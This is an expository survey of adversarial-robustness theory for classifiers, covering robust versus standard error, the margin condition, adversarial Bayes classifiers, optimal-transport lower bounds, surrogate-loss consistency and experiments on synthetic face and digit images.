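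*Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* makes a related argument about probabilities. A model that outputs the true conditional class probabilities generally does not minimize the usual robust error, which the paper calls a paradox. The paper reports an experiment with a small network trained on 60,000 samples from a one-dimensional problem, using a perturbation radius of 1. Training on the usual robust error gave probabilities that were too smooth, while training on the paper's proposed error gave probabilities close to the true ones.

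The paper also shows that the two errors differ by at most a constant C if a distance metric is used to compare two sets of probabilities. C is the average of the largest change in the true probabilities within the radius. A model that gets its usual robust error below C must therefore depart from the true probabilities somewhere. On the line at ε = 0.5, with distance measured as the difference in the probability of +1, C is about 14 percentage points. This bound is more informative than Theorem 1 because it quantifies how much a model can smooth the true probabilities before robustness by the usual measure becomes a fault.

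### The margin condition

The usual robust error keeps the original label fixed, and Suggala and colleagues also ask when it leads to the Bayes classifier. The answer is the margin condition. For a Bayes rule with labels g(x), it requires

P( some x′ with ‖x′ − X‖ ≤ ε has g(x′) ≠ g(X) ) = 0

Theorem 2 drops the requirement that a perturbation leave the reference label unchanged, and Theorem 3 also replaces the reference label g(X) with the actual label Y. The objective in Theorem 3 is

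standard error + λ · boundary error

which is the usual robust error when λ = 1. Both theorems state that if some Bayes rule meets the margin condition, every minimiser is a Bayes classifier. The reasoning is the same as before, except that the Bayes classifier's boundary error is now zero because of the data and not because of the definition. These theorems therefore say something about the world that Theorem 1 does not.

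In an experiment that illustrates the condition, inputs are spread evenly over two squares of side 2, centred at (−2, 0) and (2, 0), with a gap of width 2 between them. The label is +1 with probability 0.7 in the right-hand square and 0.3 in the left-hand square, so the Bayes error is 0.3. A vertical cut through the middle of the gap is a Bayes rule, and it meets the margin condition under L∞ up to ε = 1.

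Suggala and colleagues drew 100,000 training examples and minimised the objective of Theorem 3 over linear classifiers. The standard error stayed at 0.3 for every radius up to 1. Beyond 1, a large λ could raise the error above 0.3, while a small λ still gave a Bayes classifier. Whether robustness conflicts with accuracy depends on how close together inputs with different Bayes labels lie. Robustness did not reduce accuracy below the threshold in this experiment, even though the labels are very noisy, whereas the two conflict completely in the stripes example, which has no noise.

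The margin condition might also explain why, as Mądry and colleagues observed, larger networks are more robust even after ordinary training. If the condition holds, ordinary and adversarial training have the same ideal solution, and a larger network can come closer to it. Suggala and colleagues trained networks of increasing size on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, using small perturbations so that the condition would hold at least approximately. As size increased, ordinary training gave a lower combined error and adversarial training gave a lower standard error. Both trends fit the explanation but don't establish it, because larger networks could improve on both measures for other reasons.

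### When the Bayes label can change

Theorem 4 covers the opposite case, where no Bayes classifier meets the margin condition. For every λ above some threshold, the minimisers are then not Bayes classifiers. Let q be the smallest share of inputs, over all Bayes classifiers, on which the condition fails. Wherever it fails for a Bayes classifier, the actual label matches the classifier's prediction at least half the time, and when it does, the attack adds an error. Every Bayes classifier therefore has a boundary error of at least q/2. A constant classifier has no boundary error and a standard error of at most 1, so its total is lower than any Bayes classifier's once λ exceeds 2/q.

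On the line at ε = 0.5, q is 24.2%, and the proof guarantees that the constant classifier has the lower total for λ above 8.3. The actual crossover is at a λ of about 2.3, because the Bayes classifier's total is 15.9% + λ · 15.0% and the constant classifier's is 50%.

At λ = 1 there is no such reversal. The Bayes classifier's robust error is 30.9%, and moving its cut in either direction increases that error, even though nearly a quarter of inputs violate the margin condition. The condition is therefore sufficient to rule out a conflict at λ = 1, but not necessary. Showing that overlapping classes make a loss of accuracy unavoidable also requires a fact about the shape of the overlap.

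Chowdhury and Urner replace the all-or-nothing condition with a bound. The standard error of the rule with the lowest robust error exceeds the Bayes error by at most the margin rate, the share of inputs whose Bayes label can change. On the line at ε = 0.1, the margin rate is 4.8%, so the most robust rule has a standard error of at most 20.7%. But similar error rates don't imply similar rules. They construct a case with random labels in which the most accurate and most robust rules disagree on half of all inputs, however small the margin rate is.

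They also prove that a radius slightly too large can have drastic effects, even when every label is certain. For example, suppose half the data is at 0 with label −1, half is at 1 with label +1, and the classifier cuts at 0.5. Its robust error is zero for any radius below 0.5. Just above 0.5, the attacker can push either point across the cut, and the robust error jumps to 100%. A constant classifier then has a robust error of 50%, and no classifier can do better, because the attacker can move both points to the same place, where any classifier gives a single answer.

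For smoothly overlapping classes and small radii, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) prove in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* that the boundary of the most robust classifier stays close to the Bayes boundary. Like Suggala and colleagues, they allow any rule, but they don't require the margin condition. In any bounded region, the distance between the two classifiers is at most a constant times ε if the Bayes boundary is smooth, and at most a constant times √ε if it has corners. The result assumes that the density of the data is positive everywhere and that the Bayes label becomes more certain at a steady rate with distance from the boundary.

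Because the constants depend on the distribution, these conditions exclude the stripes if they shrink along with ε. The conditions fit the running example well. Morris and colleagues interpret their result together with earlier work by Nakkiran, which proved that robustness and accuracy conflict for linear classifiers and attributed the conflict to the simplicity of the model class. On that view, a flexible enough model can be robust with a small and predictable loss of accuracy.

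Flexible models need a lot of data, though. The finite-sample version of the result requires on the order of ε^(−Cd) examples, where d is the number of input coordinates and C is between 1.5 and 3. For ε = 0.1 and only ten coordinates, that is at least about 10¹⁵ examples. Images have far more coordinates, so the guarantee is of no practical use for them, and whether robustness reduces accuracy on images remains open.

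Limited data can also create a conflict between accuracy and robustness. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) studies how fast a learner's error can approach the best possible value as the training set grows, in the worst case over a family of distributions. For a certain range of radii, no learner can reach the fastest rate for both standard error and robust error. So even if the ideal accurate rule and the ideal robust rule are close, the best method for learning one may not be the best for learning the other.

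### Why ordinary training can still fail

Suggala and colleagues say that if the Bayes classifier has no adversarial examples relative to itself, training for accuracy alone would be enough, provided the Bayes rule were unique and training found it exactly. They give three ways this approach can fail, using two normal classes in d dimensions with means w and −w. The Bayes classifier for this problem predicts the class from the sign of w·x.

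One obstacle is a model class that excludes the Bayes classifier. In Theorem 5, all d coordinates are equally informative, but the model may use only the first half. The best such model has a standard error of about 16%, against a Bayes error of about 8%. An attacker can lower the coordinates the model uses and raise the rest. These changes cancel in the Bayes classifier's sum, leaving the Bayes label unchanged, but they lower the model's sum. Changing each coordinate by an amount on the order of 1/√d is enough to flip most of the model's predictions.

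The theorem's lower bound of 95% on the adversarial risk is too high for the numbers in its proof. The two rules already disagree on about 13% of unaltered inputs, and Suggala and colleagues' definition counts those as standard errors rather than adversarial ones, so the adversarial risk cannot exceed about 87%. The conclusion hardly changes, because a model whose error is 8 percentage points above the Bayes error can still be vulnerable almost everywhere it is right.

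Theorem 6 shows that a model can get closer to the Bayes error and still have high adversarial risk. Here only k coordinates carry information, and the other d − k are noise. The model uses the right weights on the informative coordinates but also puts a tiny weight, plus or minus 1/√(d − k), on each noise coordinate. In Suggala and colleagues' example, the standard error is 2.3% and the Bayes error is 1.4%. Yet the adversarial risk is at least 0.95, because the attacker can shift all the noise coordinates at once, each in the direction that moves the model's score toward the wrong label. The Bayes classifier ignores those coordinates, so these shifts don't change its label.

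The required shift per coordinate shrinks as the number of noise coordinates grows. In this case it is about 9.7/√(d − k), or 0.1 for 10,000 noise coordinates with standard deviation 1. With 100 it would be nearly 1, which is not a small perturbation. The theorem is therefore about high-dimensional inputs such as images, where a model can spread a negligible error over thousands of coordinates. Unlike the attack in Tsipras and colleagues' example, this one causes real mistakes by the Bayes standard, and it would be right to remove them with adversarial training.

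### Several Bayes rules and inputs outside the data

A model can match the Bayes label on all the data and still be vulnerable to adversarial perturbations, because the labels it assigns where no inputs occur don't affect its error on unperturbed inputs.

The running example shows this if we add a second coordinate that is always 0 to every input. One Bayes rule predicts +1 when x₁ is positive, and another predicts +1 when x₁ + 10x₂ is positive. Both have a standard error of 15.9% because they make the same prediction whenever x₂ = 0. Under an L2 attack with ε = 0.5, the first rule has a robust error of 30.9%, while the second has one above 99.9%. For example, an attacker can flip the second rule's prediction at (1, 0) by moving the point to (1, −0.11).

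Theorem 7 of Suggala and colleagues shows that ordinary training can produce a fragile classifier. The data vary in k coordinates and are 0 in the other d − k. Gradient descent adjusts a linear model's weights in proportion to the inputs, so the weights on the zero coordinates keep their random starting values. The trained model agrees with the Bayes classifier on the data, but these unchanged weights give it an adversarial risk of at least 0.95. As in Theorem 6, the shift needed per coordinate shrinks in proportion to 1/√(d − k).

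Neural networks can fail in the same way. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed and Yehudai, 2023) proves that standard gradient methods leave two-layer ReLU networks highly sensitive to small changes perpendicular to the subspace containing the data. Starting from smaller random weights, or penalising large weights during training, reduces this sensitivity. That fits the linear case, where the sensitivity comes from the part of the starting weights that remains after training.

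Fragile solutions can also arise for reasons other than empty directions. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) considers training inputs that are nearly at right angles to one another. Robust networks exist for such data, but an idealised form of gradient descent converges to networks in which a very small perturbation can flip the prediction on every training example. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) studies data with both robust and non-robust features, and proves that standard training learns mainly the non-robust ones while reaching near-perfect standard accuracy. In both cases an accurate and robust solution exists, but the training procedure does not find it.

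When there are several Bayes rules, someone has to choose one as the reference. Suggala and colleagues use the rule that puts no weight on the empty coordinates. Petersen and Zech use the ground-truth classifier to make the choice, and give an example of a Bayes classifier that has an adversarial example near every input because its boundary is tilted in an empty direction. They point out that a Bayes classifier can have adversarial examples only if the data don't cover every meaningful input. In the two-coordinate example, the distribution gives no reason to prefer either rule, and the upright cut would be the faulty one if the tilted rule were the reference.

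There are principled ways to choose. The convention of Chowdhury and Urner gives a point without data the label of the nearest region with data. This selects the upright cut, because the nearest point with data to (x₁, x₂) is (x₁, 0). *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (2021) similarly extends the Bayes labels to a neighbourhood around each point where data occur, and describes the result as the most robust classifier that matches the Bayes classifier's accuracy. Adversarial training also leads to the upright cut as ε shrinks to zero. According to Morris and colleagues, Bungert and Stinson proved that the most robust classifiers then converge to a Bayes classifier with the shortest possible boundary, and an upright cut through a band around the data is shorter than a tilted one.

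## The classifier with the lowest robust error

The adversarial Bayes classifier is the classifier with the lowest possible robust error. It depends on both the data distribution and the perturbation radius ε. For one-dimensional data with two equally likely classes, it coincides with the Bayes classifier at ε = 0.5, but the two differ whenever one class is more common.

### When one class is more common

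If class +1 has probability 0.7 and class −1 has probability 0.3, with the same bell curves as before, the log-odds of +1 at x are ln(7/3) + 2x. The Bayes classifier's decision threshold is therefore x = −0.42.

Now consider a rule that cuts at a and answers +1 to the right. Under attack, every class +1 input below a + ε counts as an error, and so does every class −1 input above a − ε. Moving the cut slightly to the left rescues class +1 inputs near a + ε and loses class −1 inputs near a − ε. At the best cut the two effects balance:

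p₁(a + ε) = p₀(a − ε)

Here p₁ and p₀ are the densities of the two classes, each multiplied by the probability of its class. *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Frank, 2024) uses this condition to compute adversarial Bayes classifiers in one dimension. At ε = 0, the condition reduces to the one for the Bayes cut. In the example, the solution is a = −0.42/(1 − ε), which is −0.85 at ε = 0.5.

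| Radius ε | Best cut under attack | Its standard error | Its robust error | Robust error of the Bayes classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.42 | 13.9% | 13.9% | 13.9% |
| 0.1 | −0.47 | 13.9% | 16.0% | 16.0% |
| 0.5 | −0.85 | 15.4% | 25.3% | 26.5% |
| 0.75 | −1.69 | 22.9% | 29.6% | 34.6% |
| 1 | none (always +1) | 30.0% | 30.0% | 43.4% |

As ε approaches 1, the best cut moves left without bound. To see why, suppose the attacker moves every class +1 input left by ε and every class −1 input right by ε. At ε = 0.5, the bell curves then have means 0.5 and −0.5, and the Bayes classifier for the altered data cuts at −0.85. At ε = 1, the curves coincide, so the input carries no information about the class and the best rule always predicts the more common label.

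The same attack proves that no rule of any shape has a lower robust error than the cut at −0.85. A rule's robust error is at least its error rate under this one attack, which is at least the Bayes error of the altered data. That Bayes error is 25.3%, the same as the robust error of the cut at −0.85.

The strip between the two cuts holds 7.9% of inputs. The probability of +1 there runs from 30% to 50%, so the Bayes label is −1, but the adversarial Bayes classifier answers +1. This makes the classifier over-robust by design, relative to the Bayes label. The 11.3% of inputs between −0.42 and 0.08 have the Bayes label +1, and an attacker can push them into the strip, where the Bayes label changes but the classifier's answer does not. The classifier also has adversarial examples relative to the Bayes classifier. For the 7.5% of inputs between −1.35 and −0.85, a push to the right can change its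 answer while the Bayes label stays −1.

Whether +1 is a bad answer in the strip depends on how the input got there. A natural input at −0.6 belongs to class +1 with probability 41%, but an input moved there by the attack just described belongs to it with probability 56%. The adversarial Bayes classifier is therefore better for someone who expects altered inputs and worse for someone who expects mostly natural ones.

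### Pairing inputs that the attacker can bring together

A pairing argument gives the lowest robust error for other distributions too. If two inputs from different classes are at most 2ε apart, the attacker can move both to the midpoint between them. A classifier gives only one answer there, so it errs on at least one of the two. If no input belongs to more than one pair, every classifier makes at least as many errors as there are pairs.

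*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) and *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings* (Pydi and Jog, 2019) prove that this lower bound is exact when the pairing is as large as possible and the classifier can be any rule.

In one example, four inputs are equally likely and ε = 0.5. Class −1 has inputs at 0 and 1.6, and class +1 has inputs at 0.8 and 3.5. The input at 0.8 is close enough to pair with either class −1 input, but only with one at a time, and the input at 3.5 is too far from both. The largest pairing therefore has one pair, so the lowest robust error is 1/4. A classifier with its threshold at 2.5 achieves this error by misclassifying only the input at 0.8.

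Bhagoji and colleagues note that, for finite datasets, their theorem is essentially the König–Egerváry theorem, a classic result on matchings. By that theorem, the largest number of conflicting pairs with no input in common equals the smallest number of inputs whose removal leaves no conflict. A classifier can get those inputs wrong and still classify all the others correctly under attack.

For continuous distributions, optimal transport takes over the role of matching. It studies the cheapest way to rearrange one distribution into another. Here a pair costs 0 if its members lie within 2ε of each other and 1 if they lie farther apart. Let D be the lowest possible average cost. With equally likely classes,

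lowest robust error = ½ · (1 − D)

At ε = 0 only identical inputs can pair up, and the formula gives the Bayes error.

In the equal-probability example at ε = 0.5, the members of a pair may be up to 1 apart, so each class −1 input x can be paired with the class +1 input x + 1 wherever both classes have enough mass. Pairing x with x + 2 would match the two curves perfectly, but the members of each pair would be too far apart. Sliding the +1 curve left by 1 makes it overlap the −1 curve in 61.7% of its area. Each class holds half of the inputs, so the matched mass is 30.9% of the total. This equals the robust error of the Bayes classifier, so no rule can do better. Pydi and Jog prove the same for any two normal distributions with equal variance, as long as ε is less than half the distance between the means. From that radius on, the attacker can match everything, and a constant rule with an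 error of 50% is optimal.

When the classes have unequal probabilities, some of the larger class must stay unmatched. *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (Kim and Kwon, 2026) treats this case as optimal partial transport, which moves only part of the mass. With class probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the plan that pairs x with x + 1 matches 25.3 of the 30 percentage points in class −1, which agrees with the table.

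When inputs have several coordinates, the two classifiers can differ even if the classes are equally likely. Bhagoji and colleagues solve the case of two normally distributed classes with means μ and −μ and a shared covariance. The attacker shifts each class towards the other to minimize their separation, and the best response is a linear rule.

For example, the inputs on the line could have a second coordinate with variance 1 and mean 0.5 times the label. An L∞ attacker with ε = 0.5 can cancel all of the second coordinate's mean but only half of the first's. The adversarial Bayes classifier therefore ignores the second coordinate, and its standard error is 15.9% and its robust error 30.9%, as in one dimension. The Bayes classifier uses both coordinates, which lowers the standard error to 13.2% but raises the robust error to 32.7%. Pydi and Jog show that the two classifiers coincide under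 an L2 attack below the critical radius when the variance is the same in every direction. Bhagoji and colleagues attribute the disagreement to a mismatch between the attacker's norm and the shape of the data.

The matched mass is still a lower bound on robust error when the classifier comes from a restricted class, such as neural networks of a certain size, but it may be that no classifier in that class attains it. Both papers also compute the matched mass for image datasets such as CIFAR-10.

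### Existence and uniqueness

A Bayes classifier always exists, because one can choose the best label at each input separately. Robust error doesn't allow separate choices, because the label at one point affects the error at every input within ε of it. In principle, a sequence of classifiers could have ever lower robust errors without any classifier reaching the limit. Bhagoji and colleagues prove that this can't happen for two classes under mild conditions on the attack. Morris and colleagues list several other existence proofs, including one by García Trillos and others for more than two classes.

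Uniqueness is harder to define. Two Bayes classifiers normally count as the same if they agree on all the data, but rules that agree in this way can have different robust errors. Frank instead calls two adversarial Bayes classifiers equivalent up to degeneracy if every rule that matches them wherever they agree is also an adversarial Bayes classifier, however it classifies the points where they differ. The adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy if all adversarial Bayes classifiers are equivalent in this sense.

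One of Frank's examples shows that a classifier with the lowest robust error can still make avoidable errors on unperturbed inputs. Class −1 makes up 10% of inputs, spread evenly between −0.25 and 0.25. Class +1 fills the rest of the interval from −1 to 1. At ε = 0.15, the rule that always answers +1 has the lowest robust error, 10%. Changing its answers anywhere between −0.1 and 0.1 does not change the robust error, because the attacker cannot move a class +1 input there and can move nearly every class −1 input out. But answering −1 throughout this middle stretch lowers the standard error from 10% to 6%.

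Frank proves that for one-dimensional data with a density, every adversarial Bayes classifier is equivalent to one whose regions are all intervals longer than 2ε, so any irregularity in the original regions is harmless.

Some distributions have several optimal rules that are not equivalent. In the equal-probability example, both constant rules are optimal once ε reaches 1, but a mixture of the two generally is not. In another of Frank's examples, inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the probability of +1 jumps from 25% to 75% at 0. The Bayes classifier is unique, but for any ε up to 1/3, every cut between −ε and ε has the lowest robust error. At ε = 0.3 that error is 47.5%, while the standard error ranges from 25% for a cut at 0 to 32.5% for a cut at either end, so choosing the cut at 0 gives the best accuracy without increasing the robust error.

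Kim and Kwon prove a uniqueness result for a model that penalizes the attacker for moving inputs. The result requires both classes to have densities and connected ranges. Frank's stepped example meets those requirements, so the result must also depend on a well-behaved penalty and cannot cover every case with a hard limit on the radius.

### Whether training finds it

Training cannot minimise the robust error directly because a count of errors gives no useful gradient. Adversarial training instead minimises a surrogate loss ℓ(s), where s is the model's score multiplied by the label, so a positive s means a correct answer. A surrogate is consistent if driving its worst-case average to its minimum always drives the robust error to its minimum. The usual convex losses, such as the logistic loss, are consistent when there is no attacker, but Meunier and others proved that no convex loss is consistent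 for every distribution when there is one.

Frank (2025), in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, describes the standard counterexample. Both classes are spread evenly over the same ball of radius ε, so the lowest robust error is 50%. Let the model's score be 1/n everywhere except at the centre of the ball, where it is −1/n. The attacker can move any class +1 input to the centre and any class −1 input off it, so the robust error is 100%. But as n grows, all the scores approach 0. For a convex loss ℓ, the average of ℓ(s) and ℓ(−s) is never below ℓ(0), so the surrogate risk approaches its minimum even though the robust error stays at 100%.

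Whether consistency fails depends on the data. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Frank, 2024) proves that, for data with a density, a standard convex loss is consistent exactly when the adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy. In the equal-probability example, this condition holds for every radius below 1. With probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, it holds at every radius, because no optimal attack has to leave the two labels equally likely over a whole region. In the stepped example, it fails at every radius. A non-convex loss is consistent for all distributions if the average of ℓ(s) and ℓ(−s) can fall below ℓ(0), as it can for a sigmoid shifted to the right.

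These theorems assume a learner that can represent any function and minimise the surrogate over the whole distribution. Training with an inconsistent surrogate may go wrong, but some minimising sequences still lead to a good rule.

Frank's 2025 paper adds rates, showing that the excess robust error is at most a constant times the excess surrogate loss if, after an optimal attack on the data, the probability of +1 stays at least a fixed distance from 50% at almost every input. The constant is 2 for the hinge loss, max(1 − s, 0), when the attacked probabilities fall outside the range from 25% to 75%. The condition is demanding because the attacker can create ambiguity that the original data lack. In the stepped example, the original probabilities are all at least 25 percentage points from 50%, yet every optimal attack violates the condition. For convex losses, Frank also proves a bound that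 doesn't require the condition but depends on the distribution.

### How quickly the two classifiers converge

In the unequal example, the distance between the two cuts is 0.42 · ε/(1 − ε). This is 0.42 at ε = 0.5, 0.047 at 0.1 and 0.0043 at 0.01, so for small radii it shrinks in proportion to ε. This agrees with the October 2026 bound of Morris and colleagues, which is proportional to ε for smooth Bayes boundaries and to √ε for boundaries with corners.

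The distance here is the largest gap between the two classifiers' +1 regions. Besides the conditions given earlier, the result requires that the densities p₁ and p₀ not change abruptly near the Bayes boundary. The unequal example satisfies all the conditions, but the stepped example does not because its densities jump at 0.

A rough calculation in the plane shows where the square root comes from. For small ε, the boundary error is about ε times the length of the boundary, weighted by the density of inputs. Cutting off the tip of a corner to a depth r shortens the boundary in proportion to r, which lowers the boundary error by about εr. It also gives the less probable label to a patch with an area of about r². Near the boundary the two labels differ in probability by about r, so this raises the classification error by about r³. The decrease exceeds the increase until r reaches about √ε. Morris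 and colleagues give examples that indicate neither rate can be improved in general.

The best earlier bound, from Morris and Murray, was proportional to ε^(1/(d+2)), where d is the number of input coordinates. For ten coordinates and ε = 0.01 that factor is 0.68, compared with 0.1 for √ε and 0.01 for ε. The new exponents don't depend on d, although the constants in front typically grow with it.

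Frank's examples suggest that the boundary often moves by no more than ε, and she proves this for some one-dimensional families. The unequal example fits this pattern up to ε = 0.58. Two equally likely normal classes with the same mean and standard deviations of 1 and 2 are an exception. The Bayes classifier assigns inputs within 1.36 of the mean to the narrower class. At ε = 0.5, the adversarial Bayes classifier extends that range to 2.35, a shift of about twice ε.

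When several Bayes classifiers exist, shrinking the radius to zero still selects among them, as with the upright and tilted cuts. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) proves a similar result for Barron functions, which very wide two-layer networks can approximate efficiently. Among the functions with the lowest standard loss, the limit minimises average steepness plus a multiple of a norm that measures complexity. The theorem assumes that some Barron function attains the lowest loss in the class.

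### Targets that keep the Bayes label

Three proposals avoid the strip of less probable labels by changing the training objective. Two of them let the radius vary from point to point.

*Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*, by Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri, uses an extended Bayes classifier as its target. At points without data, this classifier gives the Bayes label of the nearest input. The robustness region of each input x contains every point closer to x than to any input with a different Bayes label. The target classifier is correct throughout this region as often as the Bayes classifier is correct at x, so the added robustness does not reduce accuracy. No equally accurate classifier can have strictly larger regions around every input.

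The gain comes entirely from gaps in the data. If half the inputs are at 0 and half at 1, with different labels, the target puts its boundary at 0.5, which protects both groups as much as possible. On the line, inputs occur everywhere, so the target is the Bayes classifier. With class probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and ε = 0.5, its robust error is 26.5%, although 25.3% is attainable.

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri also show that the k-nearest-neighbours method converges to their target if k grows faster than the logarithm of the number of training examples, a stricter condition than convergence to the Bayes error requires. The method has to classify every point in each region correctly, and with few neighbours a chance cluster of wrong labels will make it misclassify at least one. They prove that slower growth fails even in a simple example where inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and an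 input x has label +1 with probability x.

Chowdhury and Urner start from a similar complaint about fixed radii. In one of their examples, four inputs are at (−1, 0.9), (−1, 1.1), (1, 0.9) and (1, 2), and the upper input on each side has the other label. The left pair is 0.2 apart, so the radius can be at most 0.1. A horizontal boundary at height 1 stays at least that far from every input, but it is only 0.1 from (1, 0.9), whose nearest neighbour with the other label is 1.1 away. A bent boundary could protect that input much better, but its fixed-radius error would be the same.

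The adaptive loss in Chowdhury and Urner's *Robustness Should Not Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2022) depends on the unknown Bayes classifier, so they also propose a version that uses only data. For each training example, they find the distance to the nearest example with a different label and require the classifier to give the same answer everywhere within some fraction of that distance. If the fraction is at most one half, regions with different labels don't overlap. Random points from these regions can serve as extra training data. They present the result as a robustness radius informed by the data.

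One-nearest-neighbour classification on the enlarged dataset still provably converges to zero error when every input's label is certain, but the number of examples in the guarantee grows faster than exponentially with the number of coordinates. Random labels cause a more basic problem. On the equal-probability line, the Bayes label at x = 1 stays the same for one unit to the left. Among 10,000 examples from that line, however, a class +1 example at x = 1 typically has a class −1 example within about 0.001, so the data-based radius nearly vanishes and the extra training points add almost nothing.

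*Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, by Pang and colleagues, keeps a fixed radius but compares probabilities instead of labels. They call the resulting robust error SCORE. Minimising SCORE directly would require knowing how the true conditional class probabilities change with the input. They tried to estimate this from data, but the estimates were too noisy to use.

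With a distance metric, SCORE exceeds the usual robust error by at most C, the constant that measures how much the true probabilities vary within the radius. Pang and colleagues therefore minimise the usual error instead, but this lowers SCORE only up to a point. In a one-dimensional experiment where C was about 0.12, SCORE fell for roughly the first 100 training steps. Once the usual error dropped below C, SCORE began to rise because the model's probabilities had become smoother than the true ones. Someone who knew C could stop training at that point, but nobody can compute C precisely for real data.

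On images, replacing the usual divergence with squared error improved existing training methods. Models trained this way with a million extra generated images ranked among the best on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack. The leaderboard ranks models by the usual robust accuracy, so the result doesn't show that the models' probabilities came closer to the true ones.

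## Synthetic images with a known optimal classifier

Nobody can compute the Bayes classifier for real photographs, so when a network is easy to fool, it is hard to tell whether training went wrong or the optimal classifier is just as fragile. Researchers can avoid this problem by generating images from a distribution they choose for each class. They train a network on these images as usual. Since they know the distributions, they can also compute the Bayes classifier and attack both it and the network. If a small change fools the network but only a large one changes the Bayes classifier's answer, the network's weakness comes from how it learned rather than from the data.

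### Faces and digits from a known distribution

Richardson and Weiss (2021), in *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples*, built 15 image datasets this way, using a model called a mixture of factor analysers. A single factor analyser generates an image as

x = μ + Az + η

where μ is a mean image, z is a short list of random normal numbers, A converts those numbers into variations of the image, and η is independent noise in every pixel. The images lie near a flat, low-dimensional sheet in pixel space, and the noise gives the sheet a little thickness. Many such sheets together can approximate a curved surface. The sheets had 10 dimensions for faces and 6 for digits.

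Richardson and Weiss fitted one mixture to each class of real images and sampled new training and test images from the fitted mixtures. Twelve datasets came from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, each with one attribute to recognise, such as smiling or wearing glasses. The other three came from pairs of handwritten digits: 0 and 6, 2 and 7, and 4 and 5. Unlike most image generators, these mixtures give the exact probability density of any image. The classes are equally likely, so the Bayes classifier picks the class whose mixture gives the image the higher density. Its accuracy was close to 100% on every dataset.

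Robustness here is the average L2 size of the change an attack needed, counting only images the classifier originally labelled correctly. On faces, changes averaging less than 1.5 were almost invisible, and most pixels moved by less than 5/255. At an average of about 3, the altered faces looked clearly different.

### Equal and unequal variances

The Bayes classifier itself can be robust or vulnerable to small perturbations, depending on how the variances of the two classes compare. Three theorems by Richardson and Weiss cover the extreme cases.

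Theorem 1 covers two normal distributions with the same small variance in every direction. The Bayes classifier compares an input's distances to the two means, so only movement along the line between them affects its decision. Almost every input lies close to its own mean, so an attacker has to move it about half the distance between the means. The result doesn't depend on the number of pixels. The paper illustrates this with noisy copies of two face images, each with 49,152 pixel values. Fooling the Bayes classifier took large, visible changes, while a convolutional network trained on the same images was vulnerable to small ones.

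Theorem 2 extends this to mixtures of factor analysers whose sheets have equal thickness and spread. The proof also assumes that the sheets within a class are well separated. As the thickness shrinks to zero, the Bayes classifier assigns an image to the class with the nearest sheet. A change of size r alters the distance to any sheet by at most r, so the attacker needs a change of at least half the smallest distance between sheets of different classes. On the male/female data, the average distance from an image to the nearest sheet of the other class was 6.2, so the predicted change was about 3.1, and the attack needed 3.3.

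Theorem 3 covers classes with unequal variances. Suppose one class hardly varies in some direction and the other varies freely. A small step in that direction makes an image very unlikely under the first class but barely changes its density under the second, so the Bayes label changes.

The running example shows the effect if we reduce the standard deviation of class +1 from 1 to 0.01 and leave class −1 alone. The Bayes classifier then predicts +1 only within about 0.036 of x = 1. Its error rate is just 0.2%, but an attacker with ε = 0.05 can change its prediction on every input of class +1 that it classifies correctly. The new prediction is also the better one for the changed input. At x = 0.95, for example, class −1 is about 400 times as likely as class +1.

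To create this situation in images, Richardson and Weiss added one wide component to each class, with a standard deviation of 0.5 per pixel against 0.01 for the others. The average change needed to move the Bayes classifier fell sharply:

| Dataset | Equal variances | With wide components |
|---|---|---|
| Male / female | 3.3 | 0.9 |
| Smiling / not smiling | 3.1 | 0.8 |
| Digits 0 / 6 | 3.0 | 0.5 |

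By a rough calculation, the wide components explain a 784-pixel digit image better once it is √(2 · 0.01² · 784 · ln 50) ≈ 0.78 from its sheet. Ordinary noise already puts the image 0.28 away, so a push of about 0.5 in the direction of the noise is enough to reach that distance. Beyond it, the label depends on which class's wide component fits better.

Richardson and Weiss count any change of prediction as a successful attack, so they call the Bayes classifier vulnerable on the data with wide components. If the Bayes label is the reference, the Bayes classifier cannot have adversarial examples, so the 0.9 is a distance to the boundary and not evidence of a mistake.

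### Trained networks against the optimum

The equal-variance datasets are the real test of learning, because a robust and almost perfect classifier exists for all of them. Richardson and Weiss trained a convolutional network and two support vector machines (SVMs) on each. An SVM looks for the boundary with the widest margin between the classes. The linear version can only draw a flat boundary, while the version with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel compares inputs by distance and can draw a curved one. These are the average L2 changes needed:

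| Dataset | Bayes classifier | Convolutional network | Linear SVM | RBF SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 3.14 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 2.23 |
| Eyeglasses | 3.89 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 2.39 |
| Heavy makeup | 3.07 | 0.83 | 0.39 | 2.36 |
| Digits 0 / 6 | 2.98 | 1.84 | 1.09 | 2.69 |
| Digits 4 / 5 | 3.16 | 2.22 | 1.02 | 2.83 |

The network was at least 98% accurate on all 15 datasets and less robust than the Bayes classifier on every one, though the gap is much smaller for digits. If a change of 0.86 flips the network's answer on an image that is about 3 away from the nearest change of Bayes label, the new answer is a mistake because the Bayes label has not changed. Most successful attacks on faces are therefore adversarial examples relative to the Bayes classifier. An average distance would not reveal the opposite fault, since an over-robust model could score higher than the Bayes classifier.

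Changing the network's width and depth made little difference, and neither did training on more data, up to a million freshly sampled images. Richardson and Weiss also tried adversarial training using TRADES, with several different weights on robustness. Only one setting produced a robust network, and that network was much less accurate than the Bayes classifier or the RBF SVM.

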